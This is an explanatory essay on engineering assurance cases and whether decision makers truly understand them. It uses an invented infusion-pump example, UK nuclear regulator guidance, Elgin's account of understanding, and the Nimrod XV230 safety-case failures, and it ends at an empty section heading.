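# Assurance cases and how well assessors and decision makers understand the system

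## What an assurance case is and who relies on it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, it is usually called a safety case. Organisations write these cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, generally before the system goes into use, and other people read them to decide whether it should.

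The explicit argument is the newer part of an assurance case. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes early methods of assurance as retrospective. Investigators studied accidents, experts wrote down practices that would prevent a repeat, and assurance meant documenting that the builder had followed them. This still works for building codes, but it works less well for a system unlike its predecessors, which may fail in new ways. Later guidelines concentrated on what a developer must achieve and left the means more open. DO-178C, the guidance for software on commercial aeroplanes, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, but its drafters did not state why meeting them is enough. A developer who prefers another method therefore has to justify it without a stated rationale to compare it with. An assurance case states this rationale, so a reader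 can see both the evidence and the reason for thinking it sufficient.

The top-level claim states the property that the author wants to establish. Sub-claims are smaller statements that together should establish the claim above them. An argument step links a claim to the sub-claims or evidence directly below it and gives the reason why they are enough to support it. Evidence includes test records, analyses, inspections and operating history. Context specifies the version of the system, its users and its surroundings. An assumption is something the argument needs and takes as given. Rushby finds little logical difference between an assumption and a sub-claim, since the claim above loses its support if either is false. However, other claims may not make sense without an assumption, just as a statement about x divided by y makes no sense if y is zero.

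Two notations are in wide use. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), developed by the consultancy Adelard, sets out a case as a diagram of those three elements and puts most weight on the written justification for each step. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, produces a similar diagram with different shapes and reversed arrows, and puts more weight on the overall structure. Rushby complains that both leave the exact meaning of some elements, including assumptions and context, undefined. This matters most in large cases, where one team builds on a sub-claim that another team wrote and may interpret it differently.

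### A small example: the infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug from a bag into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Suppose a hospital is considering a model with a limiter, a piece of software that compares each command with a maximum hourly dose for the drug and refuses anything above it. (The pump, the hospital and all the figures here are invented, and a real case would be far larger.)

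The top claim is that, on this hospital's adult wards, the limiter stops every command that would give a patient more than the maximum safe hourly dose. The phrase "on this hospital's adult wards" is the claim's context.

| Part of the case | What it states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claim 1: limits | The pump holds the right maximum hourly dose for every drug on its list. | A pharmacist's signed check of each stored limit against the hospital's prescribing guide |
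| Sub-claim 2: refusal | The limiter refuses every command that it calculates to be above the stored limit. | A record of 5,000 test commands, in which the limiter refused every one above the limit |
| Sub-claim 3: motor | The motor never carries out a command that the limiter has refused. | A bench test in which engineers measured the flow after 200 refusals and never found the refused rate |
| Assumption | Each bag holds the drug at the concentration that the pump's software expects. | None |

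The pump looks up a limit, compares the command with it, and runs the motor only if the command is within the limit. The argument is that if the limit and the comparison are correct and the motor responds as it should, the pump will not carry out an overdose command.

That reasoning depends on the last row of the table. The nurse sets a volume per hour, but the dose depends on how much drug each millilitre contains. Suppose the software calculates doses at 1 milligram per millilitre and the stored limit is 10 milligrams an hour. When a nurse commands 8 millilitres an hour, the limiter calculates 8 milligrams an hour and allows the command. But if the pharmacy has switched to bags with 2 milligrams per millilitre, the patient receives 16 milligrams an hour. The top claim is then false, even though the pharmacist's check and both test records are still correct and all three sub-claims are true.

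Even with the right bags, the case does not prove its claim, because 5,000 tests do not cover every command a nurse might enter. Rushby, who later developed the Assurance 2.0 method with Robin Bloomfield, calls such steps inductive, meaning that they give strong reasons for a claim without making it certain. He expects every assurance case to contain some, so someone always has to judge whether the remaining uncertainty is tolerable.

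### From author to assessor to decision maker

The author of the pump's case might be a safety engineer at the manufacturer, who has to imagine how an overdose could happen before arguing that it cannot. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator, judge safety cases using its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). The principles describe the analysis of safety as creative work that needs imagination and an "extensive understanding of the facility". They add that one person is unlikely to have all the necessary knowledge, so the organisation has to bring the right people together. A software engineer can know every line of the pump's limiter and never have been in a hospital pharmacy. The assumption about concentration will get into the case only if somebody who knows how the bags are filled helps to prepare it. For much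 the same reason, ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide issued in June 2026 to replace two older ones, tells inspectors to expect that the users of a case took part in preparing it.

The assessor examines the case independently of those who wrote it. Part of the work is checking the logic, that is, whether the claim follows from what supports it. The other part is checking the facts, such as whether the test records show what the author takes them to show and whether the assumption holds in this hospital this year. An assessor could test the assumption by going to the pharmacy and reading the labels. Similarly, ONR's inspectors read the claims, arguments and evidence, and may also inspect the plant to see whether the case describes it accurately.

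ONR states, however, that it works by sampling and does not assess every case fully. The size of the sample depends on the hazard, recent events at the plant, and ONR's confidence in the leadership and safety case process of the dutyholder (the organisation responsible for the site). An assessor may therefore accept a case without having followed the whole argument. ONR also relies partly on the dutyholder's own independent reviewers, whom it expects to look for faults in the way the organisation produces its cases as well as in the case before them.

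The decision maker approves, refuses or restricts use of the system, and answers for the result. For the pump, this might be the hospital's medical director, who could approve it only for drugs that the pharmacy stocks in a single strength. That restriction is sensible and easy to apply, but the director will think of it only if they know that the case contains an assumption about concentration and see what would follow if it failed.

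At a nuclear site, ONR, the regulator, gives or withholds permission, and the dutyholder's directors and senior managers decide how to run the plant. ONR counts these directors and managers among the key users of the safety case because they are accountable for safety and depend on the case for accurate and objective information. The dutyholder cannot delegate its responsibility to a contractor or to the regulator, so ONR expects the owner of a safety case to understand the case, the standards applied in it, its assumptions and the operating limits that result from it. ONR also expects the owner to have enough technical ability to understand work that others did on its behalf.

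Other people still rely on the case long after the decision. ONR counts directors as key users, along with the operators and maintenance staff who deal directly with a plant. At the hospital, the operators and maintenance staff would be the nurses and the technicians who service the pumps. The person who orders drugs for the pharmacy also relies on the case, but may not know it exists.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

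If all goes well, the hospital ends up with a finished document, a valid argument, a safe pump, and staff who understand why the pump is safe. People easily take the finished document as evidence of the other three.

A document can look complete and still contain a bad argument. Without the sub-claim about the motor, the case would still have a top claim, neat boxes and signed evidence, but it would give no reason to think that a refused command stays refused.

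Validity concerns only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Rushby argues that reasoning should be kept separate from subject matter. Anyone who accepts A, and accepts that A implies B, can conclude B without knowing what either letter stands for. He wants assurance cases to preserve this separation as far as possible, and doing so helps with checking. But it also means that a careful reviewer who has never seen an infusion pump could correctly confirm that the top claim follows from the three sub-claims and the assumption, while learning almost nothing about whether patients are safe.

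Safety is a property of the pump on the ward, and the double-strength bags show that a system can be unsafe even when the argument for it is valid. A system can also be safe without an explicit argument. Writing in 2015, Rushby knew of no serious aeroplane incident that investigators had traced to faulty software in DO-178C's sense, although they had traced some to faulty requirements. The industry achieved that record under guidelines whose underlying argument nobody had made explicit. ONR warns that producing a safety case does not in itself make a facility safe. The operator still has to put the limits and conditions in the case into practice, which in ONR's account begins with "a proper understanding of the safety case".

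Understanding is the hardest of the four to see from outside, because a lack of it may make no difference on the day of approval. The pump's document could be complete, its argument valid and every bag at the expected strength, and patients would be safe even if nobody at the hospital understood why the limiter works. But suppose the usual supplier runs short a year later and the pharmacy orders stronger bags. Someone who understood the case would stop the order or have the pumps reprogrammed first. Without such a person, the stronger bags would reach the wards, even though the document was as good as before.

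### Understanding as part of the purpose

In UK nuclear regulation, one purpose of a safety case is to show understanding. ONR sets out eight fundamental principles in its 2014 edition, and the fourth, FP.4, covers safety assessment. Under FP.4, a dutyholder must "demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards" that its site or facility presents, through "a comprehensive and systematic process of safety assessment". ONR uses "must" in the fundamental principles, instead of the "should" found in most of its others, to reflect their legal standing. It drew them from the International Atomic Energy Agency's principles, but gave safety assessment its own principle rather than treating it as part of accident prevention.

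ONR's guide for inspectors, *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (NS-TAST-GD-004, 2023), words FP.4 slightly differently, with "approach" in place of "process", and its explanation separates two duties. The dutyholder must understand the hazards and how they are controlled, and it must "demonstrate such understanding". Inspectors should also look for evidence that the dutyholder is an "intelligent customer", meaning one that can understand and use what its suppliers provide.

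The same guide describes how a dutyholder meets the principle. ONR expects the case to contain suitable analyses of the faults that the design must withstand, the probabilities of accidents and, where the hazard warrants it, severe accidents. It cautions that appearing to meet the numerical risk criteria is not sufficient. But a contractor could write all three analyses, so the intelligent-customer test is the main way to tell whether a dutyholder understands its hazards or has only paid for a good description of them.

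FP.4 applies to the dutyholder and covers only hazards and their control. It sets no matching standard for the inspector who reads the case. However, the factors ONR considers when deciding whether to grant permission include the dutyholder's state of knowledge about particular processes or effects, such as ageing.

The rules are changing. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) calls for returning safety cases to their "original purpose" as practical documents that dutyholders use to run a site safely, rather than paperwork for the regulator. This is a point about use, and is weak evidence that safety cases were originally meant to provide understanding, but people cannot manage a risk with a tool they cannot follow. The new guide on safety cases has an appendix on the failings of the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft. It also quotes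 Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which said that regimes of this kind should prompt people to "think as actively as they can" about reducing risks. When ONR (2026) opened a consultation on revised principles in July, it described safety cases as "primarily intended for operators, not regulators" and as a way to help those who run and oversee a facility understand how it stays safe. The consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (ONR, 2026), keeps "effective understanding" in FP.4 and shortens the rest of that principle to "a suitable and sufficient safety assessment". ONR plans to publish the final text by the end of 2026.

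An assurance case should show that the dutyholder understands its hazards, and it should help other people understand them too. A document that nobody understands does neither, but it can still contain all the claims, arguments and evidence, so a decision maker might accept it without noticing that the understanding is missing.

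## What it means to understand a system well enough to decide

To judge whether a director understands a safety case, an assessor needs some idea of what understanding is. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, complains that engineers usually leave this implicit, and borrows an account from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* (2017). Elgin is interested in understanding of every sort, including what people get from science, novels and dance. Her ideas apply fairly easily to infusion pumps, though she does not discuss them.

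### Elgin's account

As a first approximation, Elgin describes understanding as a commitment to a comprehensive, connected body of information about a topic. The information must be "grounded in fact", and the person must be ready to revise it when the evidence changes. They must also be able to draw nontrivial conclusions from it, and perhaps act on them.

Grasp is this ability to use what one has. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, writes that to grasp something is to be able to manipulate it to serve one's ends. A nurse can repeat that the limiter refuses every command above the stored limit without grasping it. A nurse who does grasp it can work out why double-strength bags would let an overdose through, and that halving the stored limit would restore the protection.

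Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, also treats understanding as an ability. People show it by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it, all of which rely on knowing what would happen if something were different. Understanding therefore comes in degrees and covers some aspects of a thing better than others. For example, the technician who services the pump may be able to answer any question about the motor but none about the bags.

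Elgin compares understanding to a woven fabric of commitments that support one another, rather than a single thread running from evidence to conclusion. In the pump's case, the pharmacist's check supports the claim that the stored limits are right. It also affects how much the refusal tests are worth, because reliably enforcing a wrong limit doesn't protect patients. Some of these commitments are not beliefs about the world. In 3:16 AM's interview *Understanding in Science and Elsewhere*, Elgin gives the example of a scientist who accepts a standard for how many data points are enough. The hospital's view that 5,000 test commands are enough is the same sort of commitment, which can be sensible or careless but is not true or false in the way a test result is.

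The most contentious part of the account is the felicitous falsehood, a representation that misdescribes its subject in a way that helps people understand it. One of Elgin's examples is a dripping tap. Near the point where a drop breaks off, physicists treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. The water has width and gravity still acts on it, but the model shows why different liquids take the same shape as they break. That pattern would be hard to see in a calculation that included the nozzle, gravity and every change in the surface.

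Suppose the pump's motor turns in small steps, so the drug enters the vein in tiny pulses. The safety case describes the flow as steady. This is false, but it helps readers see that the dose depends on the rate and the concentration, which a record of every pulse would obscure. For a drug that wears off within a minute or two, however, the gaps between pulses might matter, and the simplification would then mislead.

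The assumption about the concentration of the bags differs from a felicitous falsehood. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that people accept an assumption so they can continue reasoning, and it may well be true. People adopt a felicitous falsehood knowing that it is inaccurate, because the inaccuracy highlights something. If the bags are stronger than expected, the mistaken assumption highlights nothing and hides the danger.

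Understanding also has to connect with the real system, and Elgin relies on examples for this. A swatch in a catalogue has a certain colour and also stands for that colour, so a customer can learn from it what the whole roll looks like. Bloomfield applies this to engineering, saying that a test result connects an argument to the world only if it has the feature that people take it to show. Suppose the engineers chose 5,000 test commands that were all ten times over the limit. The results would show that the limiter catches large errors, but someone who looked only at the number of tests would miss that they don't show it catching a command for 11 milligrams when the limit is 10.

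The commitments have to fit together as well. Elgin calls a good fit reflective equilibrium, which means that each commitment is reasonable in light of the others, and the whole is at least as reasonable as any available alternative, given what people already accepted. Reflective equilibrium is also a method, in which people compare, revise and repair their commitments to reach that state. Suppose a patient on the pump becomes dangerously drowsy although the log shows every command within the limit. The patient may be unusually sensitive, the log may be wrong, or the bag may be stronger than its label says. Each explanation requires the staff to give up a different belief, so they have a reason to test the bag before settling on one.

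Any equilibrium they reach is provisional. Elgin regards openness to error as part of understanding, so a director who can say which observations would change their mind about the pump understands it better than one who can only defend their current view of it.

### Facts, testimony and the feeling of understanding

A director could memorise all 5,000 test results and still not know why the pump is safe. Elgin goes further and argues that additional accurate information can make understanding worse. Her example is the behaviour of gases. The simplest model is

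pV = nRT

where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Physicists also have the virial equation, which corrects for the forces between molecules:

pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

Here N is the number of molecules, k is another constant, and each further term makes the result more precise. Physicists have kept the simple model because the extra terms make almost no difference at low pressure, and a reader who sees them will wonder what they are for. A long appendix on the motor's power consumption has a similar effect in a safety case. Readers assume the author had a reason for including it, and give it attention they could have given to the bags.

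Accepting an expert's word is also different from understanding, even when the expert is right. Suppose the pharmacist tells the director to approve the pump only for drugs the hospital stocks in a single strength. The director knows something true and useful, but if a supplier offers a single-strength bag at a concentration the pump's software does not expect, the director will not see that the advice doesn't cover it. Relying on the pharmacist may still be reasonable, provided the director realises they are doing so.

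Hearing that scientists understand something does not tell people how it works, but people do not always realise this. *You Understand, So I Understand* describes an experiment in which participants rated their own understanding of scientific information at 3.11 on average when they heard that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when they heard that scientists did not. Their average ratings of their own ability to explain it were 3.09 and 2.72 respectively.

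The feeling of understanding is harder to guard against because it seems to come from inside. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 how badly it can mislead. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), Rozenblit and Keil taught participants a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They then tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again during these steps.

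Ylikoski reports that ratings fell at each re-rating after people had tried to explain, and that the participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later calculation, based on two of the original studies, that put the drop at 0.49 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating afterwards would be lower than about 69 per cent of the ratings beforehand. This is a moderate drop, and plenty of people's first estimates were still about right.

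The effect was weaker for facts such as national capitals, for the plots of films, and for procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise reports that adults judge these kinds of knowledge much more accurately. A nurse may therefore judge accurately whether they can set the pump but misjudge whether they know what makes it stop. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests one reason people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a speaker works often wants to know which button to press, so a person asked about a device's mechanism may instead rate their ability to operate it.

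Zips are very different from safety cases, so we can't assume the 0.49 applies to assessors. But training does not obviously protect against this illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics. In three preregistered studies with 607 participants in all, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024, *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*) found that power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion.

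Keil's suggested causes also give some reason to worry about assessors. One is that people mistake what they can see in an object for what they remember about it. An assessor looking at a diagram of a case can follow every arrow, but may not realize how little they remember until they no longer have the diagram. Another is that people rarely have to explain things, so they seldom find out that they can't.

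Keil suggests that this feeling signals when to stop looking for more information. People need such a signal because complete understanding of almost anything would take too long. But the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen warns that a sense of clarity can end an inquiry too early. In the pump's case, each of the three sub-claims has a record to support it, and a reader who finds them clear may never ask why the assumption has no evidence.

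### Does understanding have to consist of truths?

Many philosophers, including Jonathan Kvanvig, hold that understanding a system requires true beliefs about it. This fits common sense. A nurse who wrongly believes that a mechanical catch inside the pump blocks large doses does not understand the dose limiter, however skilfully they use it.

Elgin replies that this standard would disqualify much of science. Scientists knowingly use false models, and they expect to replace them with better models rather than with what she calls "the unvarnished truth". The falsehoods are central to these models rather than minor errors at the edge of a true theory. One example is the line without width in the model of the dripping tap.

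Such falsehoods might be harmless without being valuable. Elgin discusses the philosopher Michael Strevens's argument that an idealisation is legitimate because its false part makes no difference. Gas molecules are not perfect spheres, but their real shapes do not affect the relation between pressure and volume, so a physicist can use a model that treats them as spheres without claiming that they are. Elgin accepts most of this but thinks it understates the model's value, because the model also helps people notice that the shape makes no difference.

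The two sides are closer than they appear. Elgin insists that the patterns a good model reveals are real, and that a competent user applies only certain features of the model to the world. Someone who thinks understanding requires truth can say that it consists in knowing those patterns, and that the false model is just a tool for finding them. Whichever side is right, the hospital needs somebody who knows that the pump's flow is not really steady and for which drugs that matters, because the simplification becomes an ordinary mistake if everyone believes it.

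Elgin's position does not excuse every falsehood that people find useful. Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, an article with the same title as the later book, argues that theories containing felicitous falsehoods still have testable consequences, so the facts can defeat them. Engineers could test the claim that pulses don't matter for a given drug by measuring the drug's level in patients' blood.

### Coherent accounts that are wrong

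Another objection is that a false story can be perfectly coherent. Elgin replies that this is harder to achieve than philosophers imagine. In her view, people who invent a coherent story keep their beliefs about the subject consistent only by making those beliefs fit less well with what they believe about how they formed them. For example, an engineer might blame every failed test of the limiter on a faulty test rig, but trust the same rig whenever the limiter passes. The engineer's beliefs about the limiter would be consistent, but they would not fit with any sensible belief about the rig.

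This answer works well for an honest engineer, who can notice the strain, but it helps an assessor much less. The assessor reads a finished case from which the engineer has removed the failed tests, and what remains is coherent and supported by real results. Bloomfield concedes that conspiracy theories and other fictions can be consistent and convincing, and says that coherence therefore needs to be tied to evidence. But the remaining tests are evidence too, so to catch the fault, the assessor has to ask how the engineer selected them. Barrett and colleagues suggest similar questions, such as whether the author has left out awkward facts, or has made the case coherent only by drawing the system's boundary more narrowly. For example, the pump's case would look more coherent if its author declared the pharmacy out of scope.

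Coherence can also make honest people slow to accept something new. When a fact fits badly, reinterpreting it is usually easier than rebuilding everything around it, and is usually also right. Bloomfield sees that this gives reflective equilibrium a conservative bias, and draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt to correct it. As he reads her, when events break the categories that people think with (a rupture, in Bloomfield's terms), people first try to force the events back into those categories. Genuine understanding starts only when they resist this impulse and admit that they cannot yet make sense of what has happened.

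The pump's safety case covers human mistakes and mechanical faults, but not deliberate harm. Suppose an intruder breaks into the hospital's network and raises the stored limits, and five wards report overdoses in one night. The staff could attribute each overdose to a nurse's keying error. Each explanation would be plausible and would give them no reason to doubt the safety case. They would look for a common cause only if someone noticed that five such errors in one night were less likely than the case allows.

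At least as Bloomfield presents her, Arendt gives no test for telling a rupture from an ordinary anomaly, and a hospital could not function if it treated every odd reading as a rupture. Bloomfield proposes defeaters designed to resist forced coherence, but says he has only begun to combine Elgin's ideas with Arendt's. He lists the tension between equilibrium and rupture among the things Assurance 2.0 does not yet handle well.

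### Enough for which decision?

Elgin judges a model by how well it serves a purpose. Physicists can treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid or as a rigid shell. These models contradict each other, but each suits a different range of problems. Similarly, a person can understand a system well enough for one decision but not for another.

Suppose the medical director can approve either a six-week trial of the pump on one ward or its use on every adult ward.

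| Subject | What the trial requires the director to grasp | What full use requires the director to grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the bags | That one pharmacist fills every bag for the trial, and who takes over if that pharmacist is away | How the hospital orders, mixes and labels each drug, and who updates the pumps when a supplier changes |
| Steady flow | That the trial excludes drugs that wear off quickly | For which drugs the pulses matter, and what nurses should use for those |
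| Motor | That the bench test covered new pumps like the ones on the ward | How the motor behaves as the pumps age |
| Signs of trouble | What would stop the trial, and who can stop it | How anyone would notice a slow rise in overdoses spread over many wards |

The trial requires less understanding than full use because the hospital has simplified the situation and can reverse the decision quickly. The director must still understand what the hospital can learn from a trial. If one careful pharmacist fills every bag for six weeks, the hospital will see no change of supplier, and even a perfect result will provide almost no evidence about the biggest doubt over full use.

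Because the understanding needed depends on the decision, Barrett and colleagues say a decision maker should answer two questions about each part of a case: "Do I grasp this?" and "Does my decision depend on grasping it?" The director may not know how the limiter's software stores its numbers, and may not need to. If the decision depends on something the director doesn't grasp, the director has to learn it, rely on someone else and state why, or postpone the decision.

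The second question is hard for someone to answer about something they don't understand. A director who has never thought about concentration will not list it as a gap, or may list it as a detail for the pharmacy. To list it correctly, they need to know at least that the limiter calculates every dose from it, but they can leave the chemistry to others.

Barrett and colleagues also ask decision makers to understand why they face this decision instead of another. The director might fully understand the new pump and conclude that it is safe enough, when the more useful question was whether it is safer than the pumps already on the wards. The director can also change the decision to suit the understanding available. If nobody can explain how the hospital's suppliers label their bags, the director can refuse full use and still approve the trial, where one pharmacist reads every label.

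## How a safety case can be completed without anyone grasping the hazards

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled from a tanker over southern Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss for the government, describes what followed in a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). Within 90 seconds of refuelling, the crew had warnings of fire and smoke. About six minutes after the first fire warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

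The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had a safety case for the Nimrod, finished the year before aircraft XV230 was lost. Haddon-Cave spent much of *The Nimrod Review* (2009) criticising it. In the executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that careful work on it would have prevented the loss.

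### The fuel and the hot pipe

The fuel probably caught fire on a hot-air duct in a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace extended the system in about 1979. In about 1989, British Aerospace also installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. He considered a leaking coupling the next most likely source, and damage from a failure of the duct itself much less likely.

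Most of the wreckage disappeared, so the RAF's board of inquiry relied on photographs and recovered recording equipment. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, said in reply to the Review that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE may be right, although British and American accident investigators confirmed the board's main conclusions. The safety case documents survived, however, and their faults do not depend on which leak fed the fire.

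### From the hazard list to the signature

Work on the Nimrod safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft in service, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

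BAE Systems had to identify and assess the hazards. It left 40 per cent of them "Open", meaning that work remained, and 30 per cent "Unclassified", meaning that nobody had graded the risk. Some hazards were both, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct.

Somebody had therefore already identified the hazard that probably destroyed XV230 and numbered it H73. A later reader had to find that entry and see that it was unfinished, which did not require imagining how a Nimrod might catch fire.

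BAE Systems' own staff were in the best position to notice the gap, and some of them knew about it. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. For many of these, it had only vaguely recommended further work. The Nimrod case was therefore partly a failure of candour. But even the staff who knew that hazards had been left open did not know how dangerous they were, because nobody had done the work to find out.

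The handover meetings were the other two organisations' best chance to find out. Anyone there could have asked how many hazards were still open, or asked to see the entry for a fire. QinetiQ had never clarified its role. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the company's reports.

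The MOD team had handed the project to a relatively junior person and did not supervise them adequately. It did not read the reports carefully, follow its own safety management plan, or properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

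The MOD team then had to grade the risks that BAE Systems had left over. This gave the team another chance to recognise the hazard H73, because it could not grade H73 without looking at it. It graded the hazard "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. Army Technology reported that the team's leader said at the inquest that they had rated an explosion in the dry bay "improbable". He accepted that a higher rating would have been right and would have required further action.

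In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a specialist's summary of the Review, reports that the rupture was treated as a one-off and that nobody considered what it meant for the fleet or the safety case. Because H73 concerned that duct, the failure should have prompted somebody to re-examine the entry, but only a person who remembered what the entry was about would have known to do so.

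According to Haddon-Cave, none of the people who flew and repaired the Nimrod at RAF Kinloss, its home base, had any part in preparing the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

### Why the gap survived

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. A long record is real evidence, but it is weaker than it feels. Suppose crews had refuelled in the air 1,000 times without a fire (an invented figure). If the true risk were 3 fires in every 1,000 refuellings, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of a record that clean:

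(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The early part of the record also gave little information about the aircraft as it was in 2006. The Nimrod had no permanent refuelling equipment for roughly its first 20 years, and the RAF flew the fleet much harder from the late 1990s, when the airframes were already old. Haddon-Cave lists two similar assumptions in his 2013 speech. People thought that the safety regime must be sound because it was complex, and that they could relax because the original manufacturer was writing the safety case.

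Once people are sure of the conclusion, all they have left to do is produce the document. The work on the Nimrod became a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101 highlights Haddon-Cave's description of it as "archaeological", because people dug up old design records instead of analysing the aircraft afresh. People working this way see an open hazard mainly as an obstacle to finishing, which they can remove by calling the hazard tolerable. The same thing could easily happen with the infusion pump. An engineer might write "pharmacy informed" beside the assumption about the bags, and the table would then look complete although nobody had checked any of them.

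Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, calls this focus on the document "the biggest bear-trap" in an article that Haddon-Cave recommends. Kelly also warns that complicated diagrams give both their makers and their viewers too much confidence, even though Goal Structuring Notation comes from York. Haddon-Cave had seen such diagrams that were yards long. He objected to them partly because of their size and partly because an author who starts from the goal "the system is safe" and works downwards tends to find support for it.

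Distance from the operators made the errors harder to catch. Haddon-Cave complains that consultants in back offices wrote military safety cases for equipment they might never have gone to see. Someone who knows an aircraft only from its drawings may not know about the leaks, repairs and worn seals it has in service. We can't know that a mechanic at Kinloss would have spotted the danger in H73, but they would at least have known whether fuel leaked, and evidence of leaks would have made it harder to rate the hazard "improbable".

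Each signature also made the next one easier to give. The MOD team had reason to rely on QinetiQ, its independent adviser, and QinetiQ had reason to rely on BAE Systems, the manufacturer, which knew the aircraft best. To outsiders, three organisations appeared to have examined the hazards, but QinetiQ had not read BAE Systems' work, so its signature added nothing to it.

Haddon-Cave studied the Nimrod because it crashed, so his findings don't show how common the same faults are in other safety cases. But he did not think they were confined to one aircraft or to the armed forces. Witnesses had made similar criticisms some years earlier at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former inspector of railways said that auditors chased "paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A serving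 official called the use of outside consultants to write cases "completely ineffective".

### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He made six recommendations for improving them, which he repeated in full in a 2017 speech. He said each type of aircraft should have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. The armed services and their regulator should write the case themselves, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. It should also be SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

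He also wanted to change the name to "Risk Case", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety. This follows advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid to argue that the risks are under control and to point out where more work is needed. An engineer who sets out to show that the pump is safe will collect the pharmacist's check and the two test records. If the task is instead to list the ways the pump could give an overdose, and what prevents each one, the engineer will sooner or later write down "bag stronger than expected" and have no safeguard to list beside it.

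The government responded on 16 December 2009, seven weeks after publication. It accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, 62 in full and 18 in principle, according to slides from the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator that the MOD created as a result. The government rejected the name "Risk Case", a professional body for safety experts, and Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename the MOD's Director General Change as Director General Stability. It also refused to let the new authority decide when aircraft were fit to enter service. Blackburn's *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable* quotes the official position that the heads of the services must keep that responsibility.

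The new name was the only safety-case recommendation the government refused, so it accepted the others at least in principle. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued the same day, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the "new approach to Safety Cases" and did not mention the name. The Military Aviation Authority has since published a manual that keeps the old term and devotes a chapter to common pitfalls, with the Nimrod as the main example. That chapter may do more good than a new name, because a person can fill in a Risk Case as mechanically as a safety case.

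The Nimrod case only partly supports writing safety cases in-house. Haddon-Cave later said that the MOD had outsourced the case entirely, but according to the Review, the MOD's own team carried out the last phase and graded hazard H73 as tolerable. Moving the work from BAE Systems to that team would not have helped much, because the team needed time, supervision, and somebody from Kinloss present.

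Haddon-Cave's plan for ownership is also open to question. He wanted the regulator to own each Risk Case, whereas ONR expects the organisation that runs a site to own its safety case. A regulator that owns a case has a reason to read it, but will find it harder to judge it independently, and independence is one of Haddon-Cave's four main principles.

Shortening cases is the easiest of these remedies to defend. An unfinished entry for a catastrophic fire would be hard to overlook in a list of ten major hazards. Haddon-Cave complained that military cases covered minor hazards in as much detail as catastrophic ones, and that authors padded them to justify their invoices. Lord Cullen had sensibly suggested that a case could leave out the details of each assessment if it stated the methods and where to find the rest. But a shorter case only helps readers find what its author already understood.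 If whoever wrote the pump's case never thought about the bags, they will be missing from it whether it runs to two pages or 400.

### Designing a system that needs less understanding

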